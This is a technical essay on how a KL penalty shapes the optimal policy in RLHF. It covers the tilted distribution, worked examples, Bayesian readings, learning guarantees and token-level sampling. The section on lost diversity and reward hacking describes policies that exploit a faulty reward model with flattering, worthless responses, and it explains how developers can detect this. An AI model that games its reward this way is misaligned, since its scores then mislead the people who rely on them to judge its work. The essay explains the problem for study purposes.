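A person who asks for a translation or a summary will usually read only one, and a mathematician who needs a proof can use any valid one. If the reward measures quality accurately, the best policy for these tasks returns the best response, and there is no obvious reason to sometimes return a worse one. As noted earlier, Korbak and colleagues base their reply partly on calibrated uncertainty and partly on the poor quality of the single most probable output.

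The evidence about the most probable output is older and comes mostly from machine translation. Translation systems normally search for this output approximately. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, used an exact search instead and found that the most probable translation was empty for more than half of the sentences in their test set.

Length explains much of this. Suppose a model gives an empty translation a probability of 0.001, and gives each of the twenty tokens in a good translation a probability of 0.6. The good translation then has a probability of 0.6²⁰, or about 0.00004, so the empty translation is about 27 times as probable. Yet 99.9% of the model's samples would contain some text, with that probability divided among a vast number of possible translations.

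In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) found that searching for the most probable continuation in open-ended writing produced bland, repetitive text, while people regularly use words to which the model assigns low probability. For translation, Eikema and Aziz (2020) argued in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that the most probable output is often unrepresentative of the model's distribution. They recommended minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws many samples and selects the candidate that agrees best with the others on average.

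These findings are about maximising likelihood, which is a different goal from maximising reward. The two goals coincide if the reward of a response is its log-probability under the reference policy, ln π0(y), but nobody would choose that as a measure of translation quality, because it can give an empty translation the highest score. Any reasonable quality score would rank an empty translation near the bottom. The findings are therefore not evidence against choosing the highest-scoring output under an accurate reward.

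So the objection holds for a user who wants one response and whose preferences the reward measures correctly. Keeping the distribution is still useful in practice, because an operator can get a single answer from a stochastic model by voting, reranking or greedy decoding, but cannot recover the probabilities of the alternatives from a policy that always returns B. However, drawing and comparing many samples takes more computing than generating one response.

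### Variety from the prompt or from a seed

Another objection is that variety could come from outside the policy. Misaki and Akiba write a model's output as a function of the prompt, the temperature and a random seed. In the example, the seed could be a number u drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the function could return A if u is below 0.50, B from 0.50 to 0.80, C from 0.80 to 0.95 and D above that. This deterministic rule reproduces the reference policy exactly from one random number. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (2025) explores a similar idea called seed-conditioning as an alternative to temperature sampling, and reports that it was surprisingly effective on simple tasks designed to test creativity.

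It is true that the random choice need not happen at each token, but this objection does not solve the problem with the reward. If the software puts u into the prompt and training continues to score each response on its own, the highest-reward response is B for every value of u, so the optimal policy always returns B. The seed would have an effect only if using it increased the reward.

A deterministic policy can still give varied responses if the requests differ. If one prompt asks for a sad poem and another for a funny one, the best responses differ and the policy will produce both, but someone has to decide what to vary and by how much. Rewording a prompt is a less reliable source of variety. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's chat version was more sensitive to wording than the base model, so some of the variety from rewording reflects accidents of phrasing rather than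 real alternatives.

Jang and colleagues tested rewording on opinion polls, where the right amount of variety was known. They asked GPT-4o to answer poll questions as people with specified ages, incomes and other characteristics, and compared its answers with real polls. When they repeated each question to the same simulated person 50 times, 57% of the question-person pairs produced an identical answer every time. Changing the order of the options and the wording of the question between calls reduced the error against the real polls by 21%. Asking the model once for the percentage of people who would choose each option worked much better, cutting the error from 0.46 to 0.22. A deterministic policy can give these percentages, and ordinary software can then use them to draw random samples. Zhao and colleagues note that people who need statistically reliable samples already tend to ask models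 to write code that calls a random-number generator.

Misaki and Akiba keep the whole procedure inside the model by prompting it to write a random string and then use the string to choose an answer. For a coin flip, a model might write "k7Q", add the characters' standard codes (107 + 55 + 81 = 243) and return tails because the total is odd. They tested five models on five kinds of choice, and the method brought the results closer to the intended distribution in 24 of the 25 combinations. But the string has to differ between runs. A policy that put all its probability on one complete response would write "k7Q" every time and always return tails.

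### Lost diversity and reward hacking

Discussions of RLHF often group loss of diversity with reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward. The two problems have different causes, but reward hacking can look like lost diversity when the model repeats the same phrases. For example, Xiong and colleagues describe models that repeat pleasing but irrelevant words because the reward model scores them highly.

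Suppose a faulty reward model gives the worthless response D a score of 1.2 because it is full of compliments. The policy that maximises this score always returns D. If the fault gives a thousand different flattering responses the same score, a policy that samples evenly from them is also optimal, and it exploits the fault while still producing varied responses.

| Reward used in training | An optimal policy | True reward | Entropy in nats |
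| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty, D scores 1.2 | Always D | 0 | 0 |
| Faulty, a thousand worthless responses score 1.2 | An even mixture of the thousand | 0 | 6.9 |
| Accurate | Always B | 1.0 | 0 |

The policy in the middle row is extremely diverse and has hacked the reward completely, whereas the one in the last row has no diversity but has not hacked the reward. Correcting the reward model stops the hacking, because a high score then means a good response, but it does not restore diversity.

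The two problems also call for different measurements. To detect hacking, developers can check whether the training score keeps rising while independent judges rate the responses lower. To detect lost diversity, they have to compare many responses to the same prompt, since each response may be excellent on its own. The usual remedy, a KL penalty, acts on both problems by penalising large departures from the reference policy.

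## How a KL penalty changes the optimum

A KL penalty subtracts from the expected reward an amount proportional to the policy's divergence from the reference policy. For one prompt, the objective becomes

J_β(π) = E over responses y drawn from π of r(y) − β·KL(π‖π0).

The penalty coefficient β is a positive number that sets how strongly the objective penalises divergence from the reference policy. With β = 0.1, a change that increases the divergence by one nat improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than 0.1. With many prompts, we can still find the best policy for each one separately.

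Xiong and colleagues call the resulting problem a reverse-KL regularised contextual bandit. "Reverse" means the divergence is an average over samples from the trained policy, not the reference policy. They note that the optimal policy is stochastic, unlike in an ordinary contextual bandit.

### Deriving the optimum

We can write any reward as a logarithm, r(y) = β·ln exp(r(y)/β). Substituting this into the objective brings the reward and the penalty into a single sum:

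J_β(π) = −β · Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / (π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) ).

This would be a KL divergence multiplied by −β, except that the quantities π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) don't usually add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, Z, gives a proper distribution:

π*(y) = π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β).

Replacing π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β) with Z·π*(y) in the sum then separates out a constant:

J_β(π) = β·ln Z − β·KL(π‖π*).

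β·ln Z does not depend on the policy, so maximising the score means minimising the KL divergence. That divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only maximiser, and its score is β·ln Z.

The proof uses the fact that KL divergence is never negative, which follows from ln t ≤ t − 1, with equality only at t = 1. Setting t = π*(y)/π(y) and averaging over π gives −KL(π‖π*) ≤ 0, with equality only if π = π*.

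The distribution π* reweights the reference policy towards high rewards, and is called the tilted distribution or the Gibbs policy. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, state as a lemma the formula for π* and that it is the unique maximiser. A lemma in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) gives the exact loss from using any other policy π, which is β·KL(π‖π*) in the notation used here.

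### Which responses remain possible

The formula multiplies each reference probability by exp(r(y)/β), which is positive whenever β is positive and the reward is finite. Every response the reference policy can produce therefore keeps a nonzero probability, however low its reward.

With a KL penalty, a deterministic policy is never optimal. For example, at β = 0.1, changing "always B" to give C a probability of 0.01 lowers expected reward by 0.001. It also lowers the KL divergence from 1.204 to 1.155 nats, which reduces the penalty by 0.0049, so the policy's score improves. Moving a small enough amount of probability to any response the policy never gives has the same effect, because as that amount approaches zero, the reduction in penalty per unit of probability grows without limit, while the loss of reward per unit stays constant.

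A response with zero probability under π0 also has zero probability under π*. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that giving such a response any positive probability makes the KL divergence infinite and the score minus infinity. A fifth response that the reference policy never produced would therefore have zero probability under the optimal policy, even with a reward of 100.

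Softmax models give every text a probability above zero, so this restriction never rules out a response completely, but a less likely response needs a higher reward to become common. With β = 0.1, a response with a reference probability of one in a trillion would need a reward of about 3.64 to become as common as B.

### The example at different penalties

With β = 1, the exponentials for A, B, C and D are 1.822, 2.718, 2.460 and 1. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.911, 0.815, 0.369 and 0.050, which add up to Z = 2.145. Dividing by Z gives the probabilities in the second row of this table.

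| β | A | B | C | D | Expected reward | KL from π0, nats | Entropy, nats |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.493 | 0.308 | 0.152 | 0.046 | 0.741 | 0.0003 | 1.141 |
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.380 | 0.172 | 0.023 | 0.790 | 0.026 | 1.122 |
| 0.3 | 0.244 | 0.554 | 0.199 | 0.003 | 0.879 | 0.212 | 1.011 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.823 | 0.151 | 0.000006 | 0.975 | 0.758 | 0.539 |
| 0.01 | almost 0 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | almost 0 | 1.000 | 1.204 | 0.0003 |

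At β = 1, the mediocre response A is still the most common. At β = 0.1, the policy returns B about 82% of the time and C about 15% of the time, so it gets most of the available reward while still varying its answers. As β shrinks, C's probability rises and then falls, because a response gains probability only while its reward exceeds the policy's average reward. C's probability peaks at about 0.20 near β = 0.25, where the average reaches C's reward of 0.9.

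The value of β means little without the scale of the rewards. Doubling both β and all the rewards leaves π* unchanged. Adding the same constant to every reward also has no effect, because it multiplies Z and every term in the sum by the same factor, which cancels. It therefore still doesn't matter that the level of a learned reward is undetermined.

At β = 0.1, π* has a penalised score of 0.899, compared with 0.880 for always returning B and 0.735 for the reference policy. By the derivation, the gap between π* and "always B" equals β times the KL divergence from "always B" to π*. That divergence is ln(1/0.823), or 0.194 nats, which gives a gap of 0.019.

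The penalised reward r′(y) from the earlier discussion of non-linear objectives is also 0.899 for each of the four responses at this optimum. B has the highest raw reward, but the KL term lowers its r′ because B is more common than it was under the reference policy. The same term adds a large amount to the r′ of D, which has no raw reward, because D has become so rare. Since all four values are equal, moving a little probability from one response to another no longer improves the objective.

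### Very large and very small penalties

As β grows, r(y)/β approaches zero for every response, the exponentials approach 1, and π* approaches the reference policy.

As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference policy restricted to the responses with the highest reward and rescaled to sum to 1. The ratio of A's probability to B's is (0.50/0.30)·exp(−0.4/β), which goes to zero, as do the ratios for C and D. If several responses tie for the highest reward, their exponentials are equal and cancel, so they keep the proportions they had under π0. Suppose again that C's reward is also 1.0. B and C then stay at 2 to 1 for every β, and their probabilities approach 2/3 and 1/3.

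Any positive penalty therefore selects one of the mixtures that tie under pure reward maximisation, and can preserve considerable variety among tied responses. When B is the unique best response, the optimal policy approaches the deterministic policy "always B" as β approaches zero. At β = 0.01 the policy is still stochastic, but it returns something other than B only about twice in 100,000 samples.

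The small-β limit is more extreme when rewards have no upper bound, as in Xiong and colleagues' example of clusters on a plane with a reward that increases to the right. The tilted distribution still exists for every positive β. If each cluster is a round normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, multiplying by exp(r/β) moves it 1/β units to the right without changing its shape, so the shift is one unit at β = 1 and ten units at β = 0.1. Clusters that started further right also gain weight relative to the others. In Xiong and colleagues' plots, the samples likewise move toward higher reward and lose the structure of the original data as β approaches zero.

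### Entropy bonuses

Some training objectives add β times the policy's entropy to the expected reward instead of subtracting a KL penalty. This also makes the optimum stochastic, but its probabilities are proportional to exp(r(y)/β) and don't depend on a reference policy. *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye et al., 2024) describes an entropy bonus as a KL penalty whose reference is the uniform distribution.

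In the example with β = 1, the entropy bonus gives probabilities of 0.228, 0.340, 0.307 and 0.125. The probability of the worthless response D rises from 0.05 to 0.125 because the entropy bonus starts from the uniform distribution, which gives D a probability of 0.25.

For real text, this would produce mostly gibberish unless β were tiny, because almost all strings of tokens are gibberish. Suppose that one of the 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible twenty-token continuations mentioned earlier has a reward of 1 and all the others have a reward of 0. With an entropy bonus, the good continuation reaches a probability of one half only when β falls to about 0.0046. With a KL penalty towards a reference policy that already gives it a probability of 0.01, it reaches one half at β = 0.22.

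We can split the KL penalty into two parts to see the difference:

−β·KL(π‖π0) = β·H(π) + β·E over y drawn from π of ln π0(y).

The first part of the KL penalty is an entropy bonus. The second part rewards text that is likely under the reference model, which keeps the policy's variety within the range of plausible text.

An objective can include both a KL penalty and a separate entropy bonus. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses both to train two models against each other, one that writes subtly wrong reasoning steps and one that tries to detect them. With a KL weight of τ and an entropy weight of c, the same derivation gives an optimum proportional to π0(y)^(τ/(τ + c)) · exp(r(y)/(τ + c)). The entropy bonus therefore flattens the reference policy that the rewards reweight. If both weights are 0.5, the example's probabilities are 0.326, 0.377,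 0.241 and 0.057, which lie between those from a KL penalty of 1 and those from an entropy bonus of 1.

Juneja and colleagues rely on strong concavity, which either term provides. Expected reward alone is a straight slope, and adding a strongly concave term curves it downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount. The resulting objective has a single peak, which helps gradient methods converge.

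### A penalty and a budget

A developer could instead set a maximum divergence, K, and choose the policy with the highest expected reward among those with KL(π‖π0) ≤ K. When K is small, the answer is again a tilted distribution, with β chosen so that the divergence equals K. In the example, K = 0.026 nats gives the same policy as β = 1, and K = 0.758 nats gives the same policy as β = 0.1. Any policy within the limit that had a higher expected reward than π* would also have a higher penalised score, which is impossible because π* has the highest.

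The two methods start to give different optima once the budget is large enough for a deterministic policy. Always returning B has a divergence of −ln 0.30, or 1.204 nats, so any budget of at least that size permits it, and nothing in the objective favours a more varied policy. A penalty subtracts more from the objective with every increase in divergence, so "always B" is not optimal for any positive β.

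The KL budget needed to allow a policy that always returns the same text is usually much larger for long responses. If a reference model gives each token of a 200-token response a probability of 0.5, a policy that always returns that response has a divergence of 200 × ln 2, or about 139 nats. A budget of 10 nats would rule out this policy, but it might still allow one that always gives the same answer in varied wording, since that policy spreads its probability over many texts.

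When the average divergence across many prompts is limited, the same β applies to every prompt. The policy then diverges more from the reference on prompts where doing so earns more reward. It becomes deterministic only when the limit is at least the average of −ln π0 for the best responses.

### A fixed reference and a moving one

Reinforcement learning algorithms also use KL divergence to keep each update small. Zhao and colleagues (2024) describe how trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and PPO limit how far a new policy can move from the current one, which makes learning more stable. This limit resembles the KL penalty, but its reference policy changes with every update.

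Suppose each round of training maximises the penalised objective exactly, using the policy from the last round as the reference. The first round multiplies π0(y) by exp(r(y)/β), the next round multiplies the result by the same factor, and after t rounds the policy is

π_t(y) ∝ π0(y)·exp(t·r(y)/β).

This is the tilted distribution for a fixed reference and a coefficient of β/t. In the example, ten rounds at β = 1 give the same policy as a single round at β = 0.1, and a hundred rounds give the policy in the last row of the table. As t grows, the effective penalty shrinks and the policy approaches "always B".

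Xiong and colleagues argue that earlier algorithms which use the policy from the last round as the reference essentially still maximise the reward without a KL penalty, because many small steps add up until the reward dominates the final policy. They always use the original supervised model as the reference instead. The two kinds of KL term can also appear together. In RLHF with PPO, the algorithm limits each step, and the reward includes a penalty for drifting from the fixed reference.

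In a short run, updating the reference each round may not matter much. Stopping after ten rounds gives the same policy as using a fixed reference and a smaller penalty coefficient β, so adding rounds has the same effect as lowering β. But longer training then reduces variety, whereas with a fixed reference and a constant β the optimum stays the same.

### Where the penalty came from

The mathematics belongs to an older approach called control as inference, which treats choosing actions as inferring which actions an agent probably took, given that it did well. Sergey Levine reviewed this approach in a 2018 tutorial. In 2017, Natasha Jaques and colleagues trained a melody-composing network on existing music, then used a reward to teach it rules of music theory and a KL penalty to keep it close to what it had already learned. Korbak and colleagues note that Jaques and colleagues called this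 method "conservative fine-tuning" in that work and "KL-control" in 2019.

Also in 2019, Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI combined the penalty with a reward model learned from human comparisons of text. Nisan Stiennon and colleagues used the same combination for summaries in 2020. They wrote that the penalty acts as an entropy bonus, which discourages collapse onto a single kind of output, and that it keeps the outputs similar to those the reward model was trained on.

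The KL penalty is meant to limit the loss of diversity and protect against reward hacking. Zhao et al. (2024) stress the second purpose because human feedback covers only a tiny fraction of possible responses.

### The tilted distribution as a Bayesian posterior

Bayesian inference starts with a prior distribution over the possibilities, multiplies each probability by how well that possibility accounts for the evidence, and rescales the results to get a posterior distribution. The formula for π* has the same form. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model π0 as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence, which makes π* the posterior.

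If we subtract 1 from every reward in the example, π* doesn't change and exp(r(y)/β) is at most 1, so we can treat it as the probability that a judge approves of response y. At β = 1, the approval probabilities are 0.670 for A, 1 for B, 0.905 for C and 0.368 for D. The judge approves of 78.9% of the reference policy's responses. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an approved response is A is 0.50 × 0.670/0.789, or 0.425, as in the table.

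On this Bayesian reading, β sets the strength of the evidence. With β = 0.1, the judge approves of A with probability 0.018 and of C with probability 0.368, so approval gives much more information about which response was judged. This also explains the problem with a moving reference. Each round updates on the same reward as if it were new evidence, so the posterior becomes more and more certain without any new information.

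Some preferences are absolute, as in Korbak and colleagues' example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The evidence is then 0 for a response that contains a curse and 1 for any other. Evidence of 0 corresponds to a reward of minus infinity, so responses with curses are an exception to the rule that every response keeps some probability. If only D contained a curse, the posterior would be 0.526 for A, 0.316 for B and 0.158 for C, in the same proportions as before.

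A neural network may not be able to represent the posterior exactly. Variational inference approximates a posterior by searching a restricted family of distributions for the one with the smallest KL divergence to it. The derivation above shows that maximising the penalised objective minimises KL(π‖π*), so RLHF with a KL penalty is variational inference, as Korbak and colleagues argue.

They see a practical benefit in this, because it separates choosing the target distribution from finding a model that approximates it, and either can fail on its own. A model might perfectly match a target that poorly describes what people wanted, or training might fail to reach a good target.

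### Is reinforcement learning the wrong framework?

Korbak and colleagues go further and conclude that reinforcement learning is not an adequate formal framework for fine-tuning language models. Their main argument is that reward maximisation without a KL term leads to degenerate outputs, while methods that minimise a divergence from a target distribution, but are not equivalent to reinforcement learning, work about as well as RLHF with a KL penalty. Their example is generative distributional control, which uses forward KL. They infer that RLHF succeeds because it matches a distribution, not because it maximises reward. The penalised objective can be rewritten as an expected reward, but this gives no reason to include the penalty in that reward.

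This comparison is good evidence that matching a distribution prevents collapse, but weaker evidence about the role of reward, because in RLHF the reward defines the distribution to match. Without r(y), the target would be the reference policy. The two descriptions have the same optimum and their scores differ only by a constant, so the choice between them depends on what people want from the model rather than on the algebra.

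Someone who wants a decision-maker can accept the whole derivation and still see the penalty as a temporary fix. Given an agent's beliefs, the best action is usually not random, so a policy with zero entropy would often be the right goal. If users want ten different responses from ten parallel runs, a developer could add diversity to the objective directly, which would make more sense than keeping the policy close to a distribution of web text. On this view, the penalty is useful mainly because it maintains exploration during training and changes the policy slowly enough for the reward model to stay accurate on its outputs.

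There are two good reasons to keep a model close to its reference distribution. First, accurate rewards may never be available for complicated tasks, such as truthfully answering questions that the judges can't check themselves. Staying close to existing data then protects against bad feedback for as long as the feedback stays bad. Second, some people want a model that predicts text or represents human knowledge, not one that pursues a goal. For them the reference distribution is valuable in itself, and updating it on evidence is the right operation.

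The case for treating the model as a decision-maker is stronger when it searches the web, runs programs or holds long conversations, because what it sees next then depends on what it does. A distribution over finished texts describes that problem less completely. Korbak and colleagues' conclusion therefore seems too general. The Bayesian reading clearly explains what training with a KL penalty optimises for, but it doesn't establish that everyone should want that objective.

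It also does not say how to choose β. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that it offers limited guidance on such choices and does not yet explain why reward during RLHF training rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, a pattern Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

The tilted distribution suggests part of an explanation. When β is large, the gain in expected reward is approximately σ·√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward under π0. In the example σ is 0.248, so at β = 1 the formula gives a gain of 0.057, close to the actual 0.055. At β = 0.1 it gives 0.305, but the actual gain is 0.240. If rewards under π0 are normally distributed, the formula is exact for every β. However, the formula describes the optimal policies for different values of β, and a training run need not pass through them.

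### Learning when the reward is uncertain

The derivation assumes that the rewards are known. In practice, a learner has to estimate them from samples, and the penalty changes how much its errors harm the learned policy. Papers on this question define η differently. Xiong and colleagues use it for the penalty coefficient, β, while the later papers described here use it for 1/β, so in those papers a large η means a weak penalty. The formulas below use β.

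In ordinary reinforcement learning, a learner with an estimated reward r̂ would choose the response with the highest r̂, and no other policy could do better under r̂. For the penalised problem, Xiong and colleagues prove that if π̂ is the tilted distribution for r̂, any other policy π with the same support scores exactly β·KL(π‖π̂) lower than π̂ under r̂. This is the identity from the derivation, with the estimated reward in place of the true one.

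They use it to calculate how much a learner loses under the true reward r:

J_β(π) − J_β(π̂) = E over π of (r − r̂) + E over π̂ of (r̂ − r) − β·KL(π‖π̂).

Suppose β = 0.1 and the learner overrates C, believing that its reward is 1.0 when it is really 0.9. It will return C 32.7% of the time, compared with 15.1% under the true optimum. The three terms in the comparison with that optimum are −0.0151, +0.0327 and −0.0080, so the learner loses about 0.0095. The middle term is the problem, because a learner gives extra probability to the responses it overrates. For learning from a fixed dataset, Xiong and colleagues therefore use pessimism, subtracting an allowance for uncertainty from each estimated reward.

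If the learner overrates C by only 0.05, the loss falls to about 0.0020, so halving the error cuts the loss to about a fifth. For small errors, the loss is roughly proportional to the square of the error, because π* maximises a smooth objective that changes very little near its maximum. But an ordinary learner that picks a single response loses the full 0.1 if its estimates put C even slightly ahead of B, because it then returns C every time.

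This difference affects how many samples a learner needs. Errors in estimated rewards typically shrink like 1/√n after n samples, so their squares shrink like 1/n. This suggests that getting within ε of the best score takes about 1/ε samples in the penalised problem, compared with 1/ε² in the ordinary one. However, Xiong and colleagues' analysis gave a rate of 1/ε² for the penalised problem too.

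Zhao and colleagues proved the faster rate in their 2024 paper. Their method needs about 1/(βε) samples when ε is small enough, ignoring constants and a factor for the number of candidate reward functions. They also proved that no method can do much better in the worst case. With β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, the formula gives 10,000 samples, compared with a million for 1/ε². The advantage disappears when ε is larger than β, because the penalty is then too weak to matter at that level of accuracy.

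The method requires the reference policy to have good coverage, meaning its samples must be varied enough that a reward estimate which fits them well cannot be badly wrong about other responses. Poor coverage adds a term that does not depend on ε to the bound on the number of samples, whereas in earlier results it multiplied the entire bound.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) removes the coverage requirement for a learner that chooses responses and receives rewards round by round. The algorithm adds a bonus to the estimated reward of responses whose rewards are uncertain, so that it tries them. Its regret, the total shortfall from the best policy's score over T rounds, grows in proportion to log T, compared with √T in earlier analyses. The bound also contains the eluder dimension, a measure of how often a model that fits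 all past data can still mispredict new data, which can be large for flexible reward models.

For a problem with one prompt, K separate responses and T rounds, Ji and colleagues worked out almost exactly where the two kinds of growth apply. When β is above roughly √(K/T), regret is about K/β times a power of log T. Below that, regret is about √(KT), as it is without a penalty. With four responses and 10,000 rounds, the boundary is at β = 0.02, so a penalty of 0.1 counts as strong and a penalty of 0.01 counts as weak. With 40,000 rounds, the boundary drops to 0.01.

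Wang and colleagues analysed an algorithm with no exploration bonus. It fits a reward function to the data so far, samples from the resulting tilted distribution, and repeats. It needs no bonus because, with rewards between 0 and 1, each response keeps at least exp(−1/β) times its reference probability, whatever the current estimates are. A learner that wrongly estimates B's reward as zero will therefore still sample B occasionally and correct the estimate. The regret bound again grows only polylogarithmically with T (as a power of log T), and it does not contain the eluder dimension.

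However, the bound contains the factor (1/β)·exp(2/β), which is about 7.4 at β = 1 and almost five billion at β = 0.1. Wang and colleagues therefore conclude that sampling alone has a better guarantee than an exploration bonus under a strong penalty, but a worse one as the penalty weakens. These are upper bounds, so an actual learner may do far better than they suggest.

All of these results measure success by the penalised objective, which makes the target easier to reach. Ji and colleagues warn that an algorithm with low regret on this measure may not have low regret in the ordinary sense. At β = 1 in the example, a learner that used π* from the first round would have no penalised regret, but it would earn 0.21 less reward per round than "always B", or about 2,100 less over 10,000 rounds.

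## Generating from the new optimum step by step

The tilted distribution gives a probability to each complete response, but a language model generates a response one token at a time. The model can still sample exactly from the tilted distribution if the probability it gives each token accounts for the rewards of the possible completions.

### The soft value of an unfinished response

Let s be the part of a response written so far. Its soft value is

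V(s) = β·ln E[exp(r(y)/β)],

where the average is over the complete responses y that the reference model would produce if it carried on from s. The soft value of a finished response is just its reward. Before the first token, the soft value is β·ln Z, which is the optimal policy's penalised score from the earlier derivation.

Under the tilted distribution, all the responses that begin with s have a combined probability of π0(s)·exp(V(s)/β)/Z, where π0(s) is the reference model's probability of writing s. To get the probability of the next token, a, we divide the combined probability for s followed by a by the combined probability for s:

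π*(a|s) = π0(a|s)·exp((V(s, a) − V(s))/β).

So the optimal policy makes a token more likely than the reference model does if the token raises the soft value, and less likely if the token lowers it. When we multiply these probabilities over a whole response, the intermediate soft values cancel, leaving the tilted distribution π0(y)·exp(r(y)/β)/Z.

*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives a recursion that works backwards from the end of the response:

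V(s) = β·ln Σ π0(a|s)·exp(V(s, a)/β).

This resembles the Bellman equation, with a smoothed maximum in place of the ordinary one. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that soft values converge to the ordinary optimal values as β falls to zero. As β grows, they approach the average reward under the reference model.

The penalised reward lost by an imperfect policy can also be split into steps. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows, for a version with discounting, that this loss is β times the expected sum of the policy's divergences from π* at each step. Small errors therefore add up over a long response. With no discount and β = 0.1, an average divergence of 0.001 nats at each of 500 tokens lowers the penalised reward by 0.05.

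### A tree with two steps

Suppose the reference model starts with X or Y, each with probability 0.5. X has two equally likely endings, with rewards of 1 and 0. After Y, the reward is always 0.6. The soft value after X is β·ln((exp(1/β) + 1)/2), and the soft value after Y is 0.6 for every β.

| β | Soft value after X | Soft value after Y | Odds of X over Y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.931 | 0.6 | 27 to 1 |
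| 1 | 0.620 | 0.6 | 1.02 to 1 |
| 2 | 0.562 | 0.6 | 0.98 to 1 |

At β = 0.1, X is the better start because the model also chooses the ending, and after X it picks the good one more than 99.99% of the time. A model that compared average rewards under the reference probabilities would prefer Y, because the average after X is only 0.5. A stronger penalty keeps the second step closer to the reference probabilities, which makes the good ending after X less likely. The model prefers Y once β rises above about 1.2.

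This calculation assumes that the model controls the second step. If a coin toss outside the model decides the ending, the value of X is the plain average, 0.5, and the odds at β = 0.1 are exp(−1), or about 0.37 to 1. The distinction matters for agents that use tools or talk to people, because the model doesn't control the replies it gets. *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* takes an ordinary average over the environment's random outcomes, and notes that an exponential average there would make the recursion risk-seeking. An agent that tried to match a tilted distribution over whole transcripts would act as if it could choose lucky outcomes.

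For a verifiable reward of 1 or 0 and a small β, the next-token rule approximately multiplies each token's reference probability by the chance that the reference model would go on to reach a correct answer, then rescales. Suppose one token has a reference probability of 0.8 and leads to a correct answer 5% of the time, and another has a reference probability of 0.2 and leads to one 60% of the time. The products are 0.04 and 0.12, so rescaling raises the second token's probability from 0.2 to 0.75.

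Nobody can compute soft values exactly for ordinary text, because the average covers too many continuations. Training can still produce the right policy without computing them separately. Rearranging the next-token formula shows that β·ln(π*(a|s)/π0(a|s)) equals the change in soft value, so a perfectly trained policy contains these changes implicitly.

### Why lowering the temperature is different

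Lowering the sampling temperature and weakening the penalty both make outputs less varied, but temperature adjusts the model's probabilities without using the rewards. In the tree, X and Y have equal probabilities under the reference model, so they remain equal at any positive temperature, although tilting at β = 0.1 favours X by 27 to 1.

Lowering the temperature also differs from lowering β for a model that has already had reward training. Suppose the four responses A to D are single tokens and the model has reached the optimum for β = 1. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 squares its probabilities and rescales them, which gives 0.508 for A and 0.407 for B. Halving β to 0.5 instead gives 0.343 for A and 0.459 for B. Both changes square the exponentials of the rewards, but lowering the temperature also squares the reference probabilities, which favours the common but mediocre A.

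Tilting does depend only on the model's own probabilities when the reward is the log-probability of the whole response, ln π0(y). *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (Tomihari and Sato, 2026) uses this reward. The tilted distribution is then proportional to π0(y) raised to the power α = 1 + 1/β. At β = 1, tilting squares the probability of every complete response. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probability of every token, which gives a different distribution.

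In the tree, the two responses starting with X each have a probability of 0.25, and the one starting with Y has 0.5. Squaring these gives 0.0625, 0.0625 and 0.25. After rescaling so that they sum to 1, the responses starting with X have a total probability of 1/3, and the one starting with Y has 2/3. Token-by-token sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes the difference to the rescaling. Temperature sampling rescales at every step by an amount that depends on the text so far, whereas the whole-response distribution rescales all responses by the same constant.

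*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) gives an example where the two methods prefer different first tokens. One token leads to one response with a weight of 0.40, and the other leads to two responses with weights of 0.25 each. Squaring each response's weight and then adding the squares gives 0.160 for the first token and 0.125 for the second. Squaring each token's total weight, as temperature does, gives 0.160 and 0.250. (The weights add up to 0.9, but rescaling them would not change either preference.) Low temperature therefore favours a token with many moderately likely continuations, even if another token leads to the most probable complete response.

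Tomihari and Sato extend this to any pair of tokens. The correction depends on the Rényi entropy of the continuations after each token, a measure of spread related to ordinary entropy. If two tokens are equally likely, sharpening whole responses favours the one with less varied continuations. Calculating the correction requires information about the rest of the response, which lowering the temperature does not use. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) writes the same correction as a factor that multiplies the low-temperature probabilities. The factor has no effect at the last token because no continuations remain.

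Karan and Du sample approximately from the sharpened distribution without further training. They use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which starts with a complete draft, regenerates everything after a random position, and accepts or rejects the new version. The same approach works for an external reward. If the reference model writes the new ending, the algorithm accepts it with probability min(1, exp((r_new − r_old)/β)). At β = 0.1, it would always accept a change from A to B, but would accept the reverse only 1.8% of the time. Repeating this enough times gives samples from the tilted distribution, but each sample requires generating a lot of text that the algorithm throws away.

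### Continuous outputs

Image models usually treat an image as a long list of real numbers, so their distributions have densities instead of a probability for each output. A large enough KL budget permits "always B" in the four-response example, but when outputs are continuous, no finite budget permits a policy that always returns the same point, because its KL divergence from the reference is infinite.

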